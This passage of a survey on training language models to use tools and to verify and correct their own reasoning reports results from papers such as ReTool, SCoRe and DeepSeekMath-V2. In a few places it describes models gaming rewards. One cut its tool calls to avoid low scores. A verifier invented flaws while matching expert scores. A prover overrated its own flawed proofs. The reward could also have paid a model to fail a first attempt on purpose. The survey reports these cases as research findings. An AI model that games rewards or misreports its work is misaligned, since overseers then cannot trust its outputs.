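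Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by the sum of their digits. (One of them is 12, because 1 + 2 = 3.) Checking them all in words would take 999 divisions, so the model writes a short Python program:

```
count = 0
for n in range(1000):
    digit_sum = sum(int(d) for d in str(n))
    if n % digit_sum == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The interpreter returns a division-by-zero error with the number of the line where the program stopped. The model then has to work out that Python's `range(1000)` starts at 0, whose digits add up to 0. It changes the range to `range(1, 1000)` and runs the program again, which gives the correct answer, 212.

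A preference label for this attempt would record only that a rater liked the finished answer more or less than another one. The error message shows what went wrong in the attempt, and the model receives it when the faulty line runs, before settling on an answer. The interpreter is also still available when people use the model, while human raters usually are not.

Like the calculator in the pens problem, though, the interpreter can't check whether the model wrote the right calculation. With `range(1, 999)`, the program would have skipped 999 and printed 211 with no error message.

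*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that worked through a counting problem in words and got 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. The model then called the interpreter once, using code that contained the same wrong assumptions. The code rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. After tool-use training, it ran code at several intermediate steps and reached the right answer, 88.

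### What a tool makes possible

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a tool extends the range of solutions a model can reach, which a reward alone can't do. They consider a problem whose solution contains the output of a random function, an idealised version of the hash functions used in cryptography. With the tool, the model can look the output up. Without it, the model has to guess all m bits, so

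P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) · 2^(−m)

At 20 bits, the tool already makes the solution about a million times as likely.

The second theorem is that, for any limit on the length of an answer, some problems are too large to work through in words but easy to solve with a program. For example, a program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but writing out every check in words would take many millions. This result is more relevant to ordinary mathematics than the first, since few competition problems ask for the output of a random function.

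Both proofs assume that a model with a tool can ignore the tool and still do everything it did before, but this may not hold in practice. Cheng and colleagues tested the Qwen3 model from the counting example on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. Its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0% when they gave it access to a Python interpreter, even though it almost never used the interpreter.

Training can more than make up for this. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with an interpreter, then gave it and the original text-only model 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard problems. Only the tool-trained model ever succeeded on 15.4% of the problems, compared with 1.8% where only the text-only model did.

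The text-only model in this test hadn't had the reinforcement learning, so the tool's measured benefit includes whatever that training contributed. The contribution was probably modest, because earlier work that Lin and Xu cite found that reinforcement learning without tools often adds little, or even does harm, when a model has this many tries. The tool also helped on problems that depend mostly on abstract insight. The model used code to try small cases and test guesses, and it led by about nine points.

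### Imitating tool calls or practising them

Feng and colleagues made the clearest comparison of tool-use and text-only training in mathematics, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For the imitation stage, they took existing reasoning traces and had a language model replace the hand calculations with code and its output. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no bonus for using the tool. The text-only run also began with imitation, but of traces without code.

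| Training | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.7% | not reported |
| Imitation | Yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | No | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Practice with the tool helped the model far more than practice without it or imitation alone. It took only 400 updates, compared with more than 1,000 for the text-only run. By the end, the model used code in nearly 98% of its answers, called it earlier, and wrote answers that were about 40% shorter. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, but a gain of 26 points over imitation means about eight more problems solved, which is unlikely to be luck.

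Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved on imitation. Imitation raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on BeyondAIME with the tool from 50.3% to 53.3%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 71.3%. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports a similar improvement, particularly in smaller models.

Some of this improvement is greater consistency. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model that had learned to call a tool by imitation was then trained with reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number game from the previous section. Its average number of working tool calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also rose. The main change was that it solved problems in nearly all of its 16 attempts that it had previously solved in only some. The tool may let the model find new solutions, as Lin and Xu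 argue, while reinforcement learning mostly makes the model use them reliably.

The imitation stage still matters because it sets the style of tool use the model goes on to practise. Cheng and colleagues compared two almost equally accurate teacher models, one that wrote many short pieces of code that built on earlier results and one that wrote long, self-contained programs. The student model did better when it imitated the short pieces, which a small model can write with fewer mistakes. It also did better when the examples came from problems that the teacher solved more often with the tool than without it, scoring 75.0% on HMMT, another competition, compared with 69.6% for randomly chosen problems.

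A few examples in the prompt might replace imitation altogether. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 64.1% and 51.7% on the two AIME exams with this method, close to ReTool's 67.0% and 49.3%. The paper lists both results under Qwen3-8B, but ReTool's figures are identical to those Feng and colleagues published for their 32-billion-parameter model, so the paper is probably comparing two different base models.

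Reinforcement learning has a much smaller lead on search tasks. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions that need several searches. The examples came from a much stronger DeepSeek model, and filtered imitation used only the ones that ended in a right answer. The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which I describe below.

| Training | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Frames | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
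|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 18.6% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 18.6% |
| Imitation | 62.1% | 20.1% | 37.5% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| Imitation, then filtered imitation | 64.3% | 22.5% | 40.7% | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 23.6% | 43.6% | 10.1% | 19.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with corrected steps | 73.9% | 29.5% | 46.4% | 13.8% | 23.0% |

Across the five tests, ordinary reinforcement learning scored only about one point higher on average than filtered imitation, and on GAIA it did worse. The base model, the teacher and the amount of data all differ from ReTool's, so the contrast with mathematics could have several causes. One likely cause is that an interpreter's output is exact, while search results are often irrelevant or misleading.

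### Rewards for single calls

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can penalize a good tool call. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, describe a model that had to name a French nobleman's paternal grandfather. It first searched for the nobleman's father and found the right name, but then gave that name as its answer. The answer was wrong, so training made the useful search less likely as well.

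This is the credit assignment problem again, and Ma and colleagues addressed it with a method that resembles a process reward model for mathematics. They used DeepSeek-R1 to label every call in a set of search attempts, giving a score of 1 only if the call was both necessary and well written. They then trained a small model on 10,000 labelled attempts to score each call during reinforcement learning, in addition to the check on the final answer. For mathematics, they trained a similar scorer on 20,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering tests for search and five mathematics tests for Python.

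| Model and tool | Practice without the tool | Practice with the tool | With rewards for calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 23.4% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 28.6% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Python | 36.1% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Python | 42.8% | 52.2% | 53.7% |

These runs used GRPO, and Ma and colleagues repeated the last two columns with PPO. Rewarding tool calls raised scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points in all eight comparisons, which is small compared with the 7 to 19 points gained from having the tool at all. Some individual results are also fragile, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain, most of which came from the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

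Rewarding individual tool calls gives the model another way to hack the reward. When Ma and colleagues compared the scores of all calls in a group with one average, the model learned to avoid low scores by making fewer calls. They therefore compared first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. They also gave these rewards a weight of only 0.01 in GRPO and 0.05 in PPO.

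Lin and Xu had a related problem when they tried a small bonus for using code early. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, and four of them earn 1.05 for early code while the other four earn 0.95. After GRPO's scaling, the first four get +1 and the other four get −1, so half of the right answers count as failures because of a difference of 0.1. In Lin and Xu's experiment, training collapsed. They fixed this by adding a limited bonus after the scaling instead of before. The first code call then came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed the same, so more tool use isn't a good goal in itself.

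Partial credit is more useful when a model almost never completes a task. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on office tasks with databases, calendars and email. A language model checked each attempt against a list of essential steps, and the reward was the share completed, so three steps out of five earned 0.6. After training, the model met at least half of the requirements on 31.9% of test tasks, up from 15.8%. Dumitru and colleagues work for Scale, which offers the training data to customers. They don't report a run with rewards for final success only, so the result shows that this training works but not how much the partial credit contributed.

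In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on final answers. Those trained on step labels were better at picking the best of several tool-use attempts, by 19% when a base model made the attempts and 11% when a fine-tuned model did. Like Lightman and colleagues' results in mathematics, this is evidence about choosing among attempts, not about training a model on the scores.

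### Search results that mislead later steps

A vague search query brings back irrelevant pages, which stay in the text the model reads at every later step. Gao, Guo and colleagues argue that one bad step makes another more likely. They gave two Qwen3 models the same questions with either a commercial search engine or a less accurate one that covered only Wikipedia. Both models were less accurate with the second engine, and the weaker model's accuracy fell more. This fits their argument, but the second engine may also have lacked some of the answers, which would lower accuracy even if irrelevant pages didn't mislead the models.

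Their remedy is to have a second model, the critic, step in during the attempt. The critic reads each search and its results and scores the step from 0 to 10. If the score is 3 or lower, the attempt resumes from just before that step with a rewritten search. The model then trains on a mixture of corrected attempts and its own uncorrected ones. When a corrected attempt still fails, training leaves out the rewritten steps so it doesn't penalize them.

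This raised the average score in the search table by almost four points over ordinary reinforcement learning, with roughly the same amount of generated text. But with about twice as many rewritten steps, the average fell below that of ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the critic had started to replace steps that were good enough.

The DeepSeek model was the critic for the search tasks, so some of the gain may come from the knowledge of a stronger teacher. But Gao, Guo and colleagues also tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with the 8-billion-parameter model as its own critic. The model completed 51.4% of familiar kinds of task, up from 45.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar kinds, it completed 55.2%, up from 53.2%. Timely correction therefore seems to help even without a stronger teacher, though less on unfamiliar tasks.

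### Collapse on long tasks

Training on long tool tasks sometimes fails completely. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a test in which a model must call several tools over a conversation. The models earned a positive reward only for completing the whole conversation correctly.

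In one run, the model at first kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Then pieces of the tool-call format appeared inside its replies. By the end, it wrote little more than the marker that opens a tool call and then the marker that ends its turn. Reinforcement learning had made these markers far too likely.

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of adding correct examples. The table shows average accuracy at the end of training.

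| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 16.75% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 17.25% | 0.0% |
| Correct solutions mixed in with the model's attempts | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Alternating with imitation on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| Alternating with imitation and written reflections | 25.75% | 19.5% |

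Alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation worked for both models. Whenever every attempt at a task failed, the model imitated the correct solution in a separate stage, then returned to reinforcement learning. In the last version, it also learned to reproduce a language model's comments on the strengths and mistakes of its own attempts. Mixing correct solutions directly into reinforcement learning didn't help, probably because they were too different from what the model would write.

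The collapsed model could still use tools. Hao and colleagues tested the smaller model on new tasks from another test, ACEBench. After reinforcement learning alone, it scored 0.0% in the format it had trained on but 24.75% in ACEBench's own format, close to its score before training (26.0%).

That second test also showed that the remedies transferred poorly to a new format and new tasks. In the new format, the two alternating versions scored only 8.75% and 12.0%, and the model trained by imitation alone scored zero. Even in the familiar format, all of them did worse on the new tasks than the untrained model, which scored 31.6%. The gains on BFCL-V3 therefore came partly from fitting one test and its format. The study used two very small models and 300 training tasks, so it is better evidence of how training collapses than of how to teach tool use in general.

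Cheng and colleagues found that the length of the imitation stage can determine whether reinforcement learning collapses. They started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 or 16 passes through the examples, and only the run with 8 avoided collapse. After one pass, the model called tools often but badly, and reinforcement learning strengthened those habits. After 16, it was more accurate than after 8 but had begun to copy the teacher's quirks, so high accuracy after imitation doesn't guarantee stable reinforcement learning. Training also needed fresh data. It collapsed with four updates on each batch of attempts but stayed stable with one.

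### Taking the tool away

Cheng and colleagues also tested their models without the interpreter. The 4-billion-parameter model's text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1% after it was trained to imitate only examples that used the interpreter. It had learned to reason in code, so it still wrote programs, made up their output and continued from there. It reached the length limit on 44% of its answers. Mixing text-only examples into the training brought accuracy back up to 49.0%, and the full recipe with reinforcement learning raised it to 58.5%.

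Part of the gain therefore survives.

| Average on five competition tests | Before training, no tool | After training, with tool | After training, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model | 58.2% | 72.2% | 61.7% |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 67.1% | 81.9% | 72.8% |

When reasoning in text only, the smaller model kept a quarter of its improvement and the larger one nearly two fifths. Training on hard problems without a tool might have improved their text-only reasoning as much, but Cheng and colleagues don't report such a run.

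*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) makes that comparison for models that answer questions about images and can zoom in on details. The researchers trained two models with the zoom tool, then repeated the training without it. When they tested all the models without the tool, both kinds of training gave nearly the same accuracy throughout. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a similar model that never had the tool ended at 58.1%, 1.1% below one that used it early in training and then stopped. Early tool use may have helped that model explore, but a gap this small could also be due to chance. If the same is true in mathematics, most of what Cheng and colleagues' models kept came from practice rather than the tool.

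A model can also forget how to use tools if it trains only on answering without them. *SpatialCLI* (2026) trains a model to answer spatial questions both with and without tools. A version trained only without tools used them erratically when it got them back, calling them on 40.3% of questions but averaging 51 calls on each of those. The version trained both ways called them on 81.5% of questions and averaged fewer than two calls on each. A model that has to work in both settings therefore probably needs practice in both.

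## Experiments on checking and correcting one's own work

Without a tool's error messages, a model has to judge for itself whether its answer is right, find any error, and fix it. It can have one of these skills without the others.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a caretaker who works eight hours a day and has five days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each. The problem is to find what percentage of each working day goes on cleaning. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters divided the 1,200 minutes of cleaning by the 480 minutes in one working day and got 250%. It correctly wrote that this was impossible and that there must be a mistake, but it couldn't find the error and kept repeating the same division. After training in self-correction, the model still blamed the wrong step more than once, but eventually noticed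 that the work was spread over five days and reached the correct answer of 50%.

### Reviewing an answer without help

In 2023, several papers reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of the best-known gains to experiments that stopped the reviews as soon as the answer matched the known solution, so a review could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without this stopping rule, for up to two rounds. In each round, the model criticised its answer and then answered the question again.

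| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With reviews that stop at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | not reported |

Even the gains with help are less impressive than they look. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, so a model that started at 75.8% and then guessed twice among the remaining options on each question it got wrong would reach about 88%.

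When GPT-3.5 changed its answers on GSM8K, it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Llama 2 lost 18.5 points after one review that asked it to report serious problems, but only 4 points when asked to verify the answer and explain. Asking for problems may suggest to the model that the answer is wrong. A majority vote over nine separate GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model, also with nine responses in total, scored 83.0%.

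Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. People with no special expertise almost always agreed on where it was. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

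To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues gave it the location of each mistake and had it write a different step there and continue. This corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected about half as many on four of the five tasks, so some of the success came from trying a different step. But knowing the location clearly helped, so finding the error was a large part of the difficulty.

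Whether a review pays off also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) · r − a · d

so a review helps only if a is below r / (r + d). On a task about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues' method repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones, which puts the limit at about 87%. As they point out, a model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The better a model is at solving problems, the more careful its reviews have to be.

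### Training a model to correct itself

These failures came from models without special training in self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach the skill to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After the model attempted a problem from MATH, they used a fixed instruction to tell it that there might be an error, without revealing whether there was one, and to ask it to correct any error and rewrite the solution.

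The table shows the results on MATH500. The last two columns give shares of all problems, so accuracy on the second attempt equals accuracy on the first, plus the share of wrong answers corrected, minus the share of correct answers made wrong.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
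| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation training changed scores on the second attempt by between −14.2 and +1.8 points. The worst result came from training only on traces in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. These traces all start with a mistake, so the model gets no practice at leaving a right answer alone. Adding examples that start and end with a right answer fixed this, but the model then made very few changes. In one case it neither corrected any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones.

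One of the two causes of failure that Kumar and colleagues identify is that the traces contain mistakes the model made before training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting these mistakes and worse at correcting its new ones. Training on paired answers likewise raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it reviewed its own programs.

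The other cause is that the model can learn to leave its first answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes the problem of old mistakes but not this one, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct errors or by improving its first answer and repeating it. In practice, the first and second answers improved together, and the gap between them didn't grow.

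Their own method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages, with an answer checker supplying the rewards. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong drift penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would write. The model can't gain by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus for progress:

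reward for the second attempt = r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer scores 3, repeating a right one scores 1, and spoiling a right one scores −2. In principle, a model could raise its total by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, because a failure followed by a fix scores 3 in total while two right answers score 2. There is no sign that it did, since first attempts were 60.0% accurate with and without the bonus. Removing the bonus cut the gain on the second attempt from 4.4 points to 2.6, and removing the first stage cut it to 2.2.

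The abstract reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. That figure is the difference between two changes from first attempt to second: the model trained with SCoRe gains only 4.4 points, or 22 of the 500 problems, while the untrained model loses 11.2. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers.

Ordinary training had already produced much of this improvement. The model trained to answer once, which had never practised correction, lost only 2.4 points on its second attempt. Its single answer was right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's final answers were 2.6 points better, but required writing two solutions. The second attempt was still a good use of computation. With a majority vote over 32 solutions per problem, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent, and by 10.5 when half of them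 were corrections of the other half.

The result for programs was stronger. On HumanEval, after SCoRe training, the model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, compared with a rise of 3.0 points before training. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, so they don't know whether a third attempt would help.

### Training a model only to judge its answers

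Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge solutions, not to correct them. Each model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and an answer checker labelled them right or wrong. The researchers then dropped problems that the model never solved and chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict. The model was then shown a problem with one of its own solutions and rewarded if its verdict matched the checker's. For the pens problem, it would be rewarded for calling 7.80 wrong, but not for correcting it to 7.20.

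Three Qwen2.5 models were trained this way and compared with copies trained only to solve problems. Their judgement was tested on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the scores measure how well they judge solutions in general, not how well they judge their own.

| Model | Correct verdicts, untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
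| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the smallest model started below chance, and learning to solve problems didn't improve its judgement. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse at judging as it learned to solve. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't improve judgement to match. But at 7 billion parameters, learning to solve improved judgement almost as much as training it directly (4.4 points against 5.0). They tested nothing larger, so the gap may matter less for the much bigger models that people use.

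The researchers also had the smallest model write 32 solutions to each problem, judge its own solutions, and combine its verdicts with a majority vote. When the model had been trained to judge solutions, its verdicts raised accuracy on MATH500 from 55.2% to 56.4% and on OlympiadBench from 25.8% to 27.2%. The verdicts of the untrained model and the model trained to solve problems made little difference or lowered accuracy.

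The more surprising result is that models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

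Averaged over six mathematics tests, the largest model's answers were about a quarter as long when it had been trained to judge solutions as when it had been trained to solve problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues think models trained to judge check their work only when they suspect an error, and so write fewer pointless checks. Training to solve problems may instead have made the other models wordier, because the reward did not discourage long answers.

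Matching a model trained to solve problems means little if that training barely improved it. The comparison doesn't list the untrained models' accuracy, but a separate test suggests that neither kind of training helped the smallest model much. With a majority vote over 32 answers, it solved 52.2% of MATH500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve, and 55.2% after training to judge. Judging also gives a model practice at solving, since it often has to work through a problem to tell whether a solution is right.

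In a further test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and each model had to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the others, while training to solve improved only marginally on no training. This is the best evidence in the study that learning to judge also helps a model recover from an error.

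Alternating training between solving and judging raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on solving alone.

### Correcting a single step

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trains models to interrupt themselves as soon as they make a mistake, whereas SCoRe trains them to rewrite a whole solution after finishing it. The method, SFS-DPO, has two stages, both based on pairs of steps. In the first, which already existed as a method called Step-DPO, the model sees the correct opening of a solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one.

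In the second stage, the opening ends in a wrong step. For the pens problem, it might end with "the discount takes off 20 pence". The preferred continuation would acknowledge the mistake and give the right step, "10% of 8 pounds is 80 pence", while the rejected one would continue from the mistake to 7.80 pounds. A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the mistake.

SFS-DPO raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the gain on MATH came from the first stage, since Step-DPO alone raised accuracy by about 0.9 points. Adding the explanations brought the total gains to 1.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K. Practice at correction did not help one Qwen model by itself. The model scored 53.9% on MATH before training, 53.1% after the correction stage alone, and 55.6% after both stages.

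Noticing more errors didn't lead to more right answers either. The researchers compared SFS-DPO with S²R, an earlier method that starts with imitation, on Llama 3.1 8B. After S²R training, the model flagged 54.6% of its wrong steps and solved 48.7% of MATH problems. After SFS-DPO training, it flagged 33.2% and solved 51.0%, barely more than the 50.4% it solved before either kind of training. A model that flags many steps can also interrupt sound reasoning, but the researchers didn't measure how often that happened in this comparison.

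### Proofs that the model grades itself

An answer checker can't grade a proof, because it doesn't check the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a large model to grade proofs, including its own. (Zhou and colleagues later used this model as the judge in *Reasoning Arena*.) The training started with ratings from mathematical experts, who gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had small errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw.

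A verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. This allowed reward hacking, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it listed. Experts therefore also rated the verifier's criticisms, and Shao, Luo and colleagues trained another model on those ratings to check whether the flaws were real. Adding this model's verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the scores less accurate. The quality figures came from the same model used in the reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

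Next came the model that writes proofs. At first it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could use criticism from outside, but didn't apply the same standard to itself. The researchers made it grade each proof it wrote, and used this reward:

R = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment counts as high-quality only if the model gives the proof the same score as the verifier does and the flaws it lists are real. A perfect proof that the model rates as perfect earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and correctly explains the flaws, and nothing if the model rates it as perfect, so reporting a failure accurately always earns more than hiding it.

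As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot errors in them. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and kept a criticism only if most of several further checks confirmed it. A proof in which no check found a real flaw received a score of 1. These automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

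The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, which came from an extensive search. The model began with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 criticisms of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually still identify the real flaws in its proof. The model had become better at judging proofs and finding errors than at repairing them, the opposite of what Tyen and colleagues found in 2023.

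Shao, Luo and colleagues don't report a version trained without the reward for self-assessment, so it's unclear how much of the system's success depended on that reward. But the system shows that human ratings can be used to begin training a model to check its own work. Experts gave these ratings by scoring proofs against a written standard, which is very different from recording which proof a rater liked better.

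None of the studies in this section tests whether human preference labels can teach a model to check and correct its own work. SFS-DPO uses a preference loss, but its pairs consist of steps known to be right or wrong, not raters' choices. The closest evidence is McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, which was trained to find bugs in programs using comparisons by raters who knew where the bugs were. There is some reason to expect that ordinary comparisons of finished answers would discourage self-correction, because the simulated rater preferred solutions without backtracking.

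### Whether visible checks change the answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me check that". DeepSeek drew attention to these "aha moments" when it introduced R1. Many people took them as evidence that reinforcement learning with an answer checker teaches self-correction.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after each possible final answer in their solutions, using 3,427 solutions per model. More than 90% of these later passages kept the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

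Even a perfect checker would confirm 85% of a model's first answers if 85% of them were right, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself. The study leaves out corrections a model makes before its first answer, such as noticing a slip halfway through a calculation. The later checks did help somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, while its solutions became 30% shorter.

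Kang and colleagues' training experiments are stronger evidence that models don't learn correction from such passages. The researchers cut reasoning traces off after the first, second or later appearance of the answer, up to the sixth, and trained two models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six appearances were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra passages show the model more ways to approach a problem.

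They also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction, from none to all. Whatever the share, a model's next answer after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker improved two models' first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but increased the contribution of later checks by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. These results agree with Kumar and colleagues' finding that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to improve its answer on a second attempt.

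d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in the middle of a solution, which Kang and colleagues' method could miss. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected over a million solutions to mathematics problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, saving the model at regular intervals. GPT-4o marked the solutions in which the model changed its approach. Only about 6% did, the share didn't grow with training, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. A model may change its approach more often on problems it finds hard, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the change did harm.

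Asking the models to reconsider worked better. When a model had been uncertain about its answer, a prompt to think again raised accuracy on MATH500 by 8.4 points. Because the prompt targeted uncertain answers, fewer correct answers were at risk of being changed, which may explain why this looks like the reverse of Huang and colleagues' result. Some of the gain may also come from simply trying again, since an unusually uncertain attempt is probably worse than the model's average attempt at the same problem.

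Even when a check is correct, the model may not use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the change in the probability of its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

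score = ½ · ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed| )

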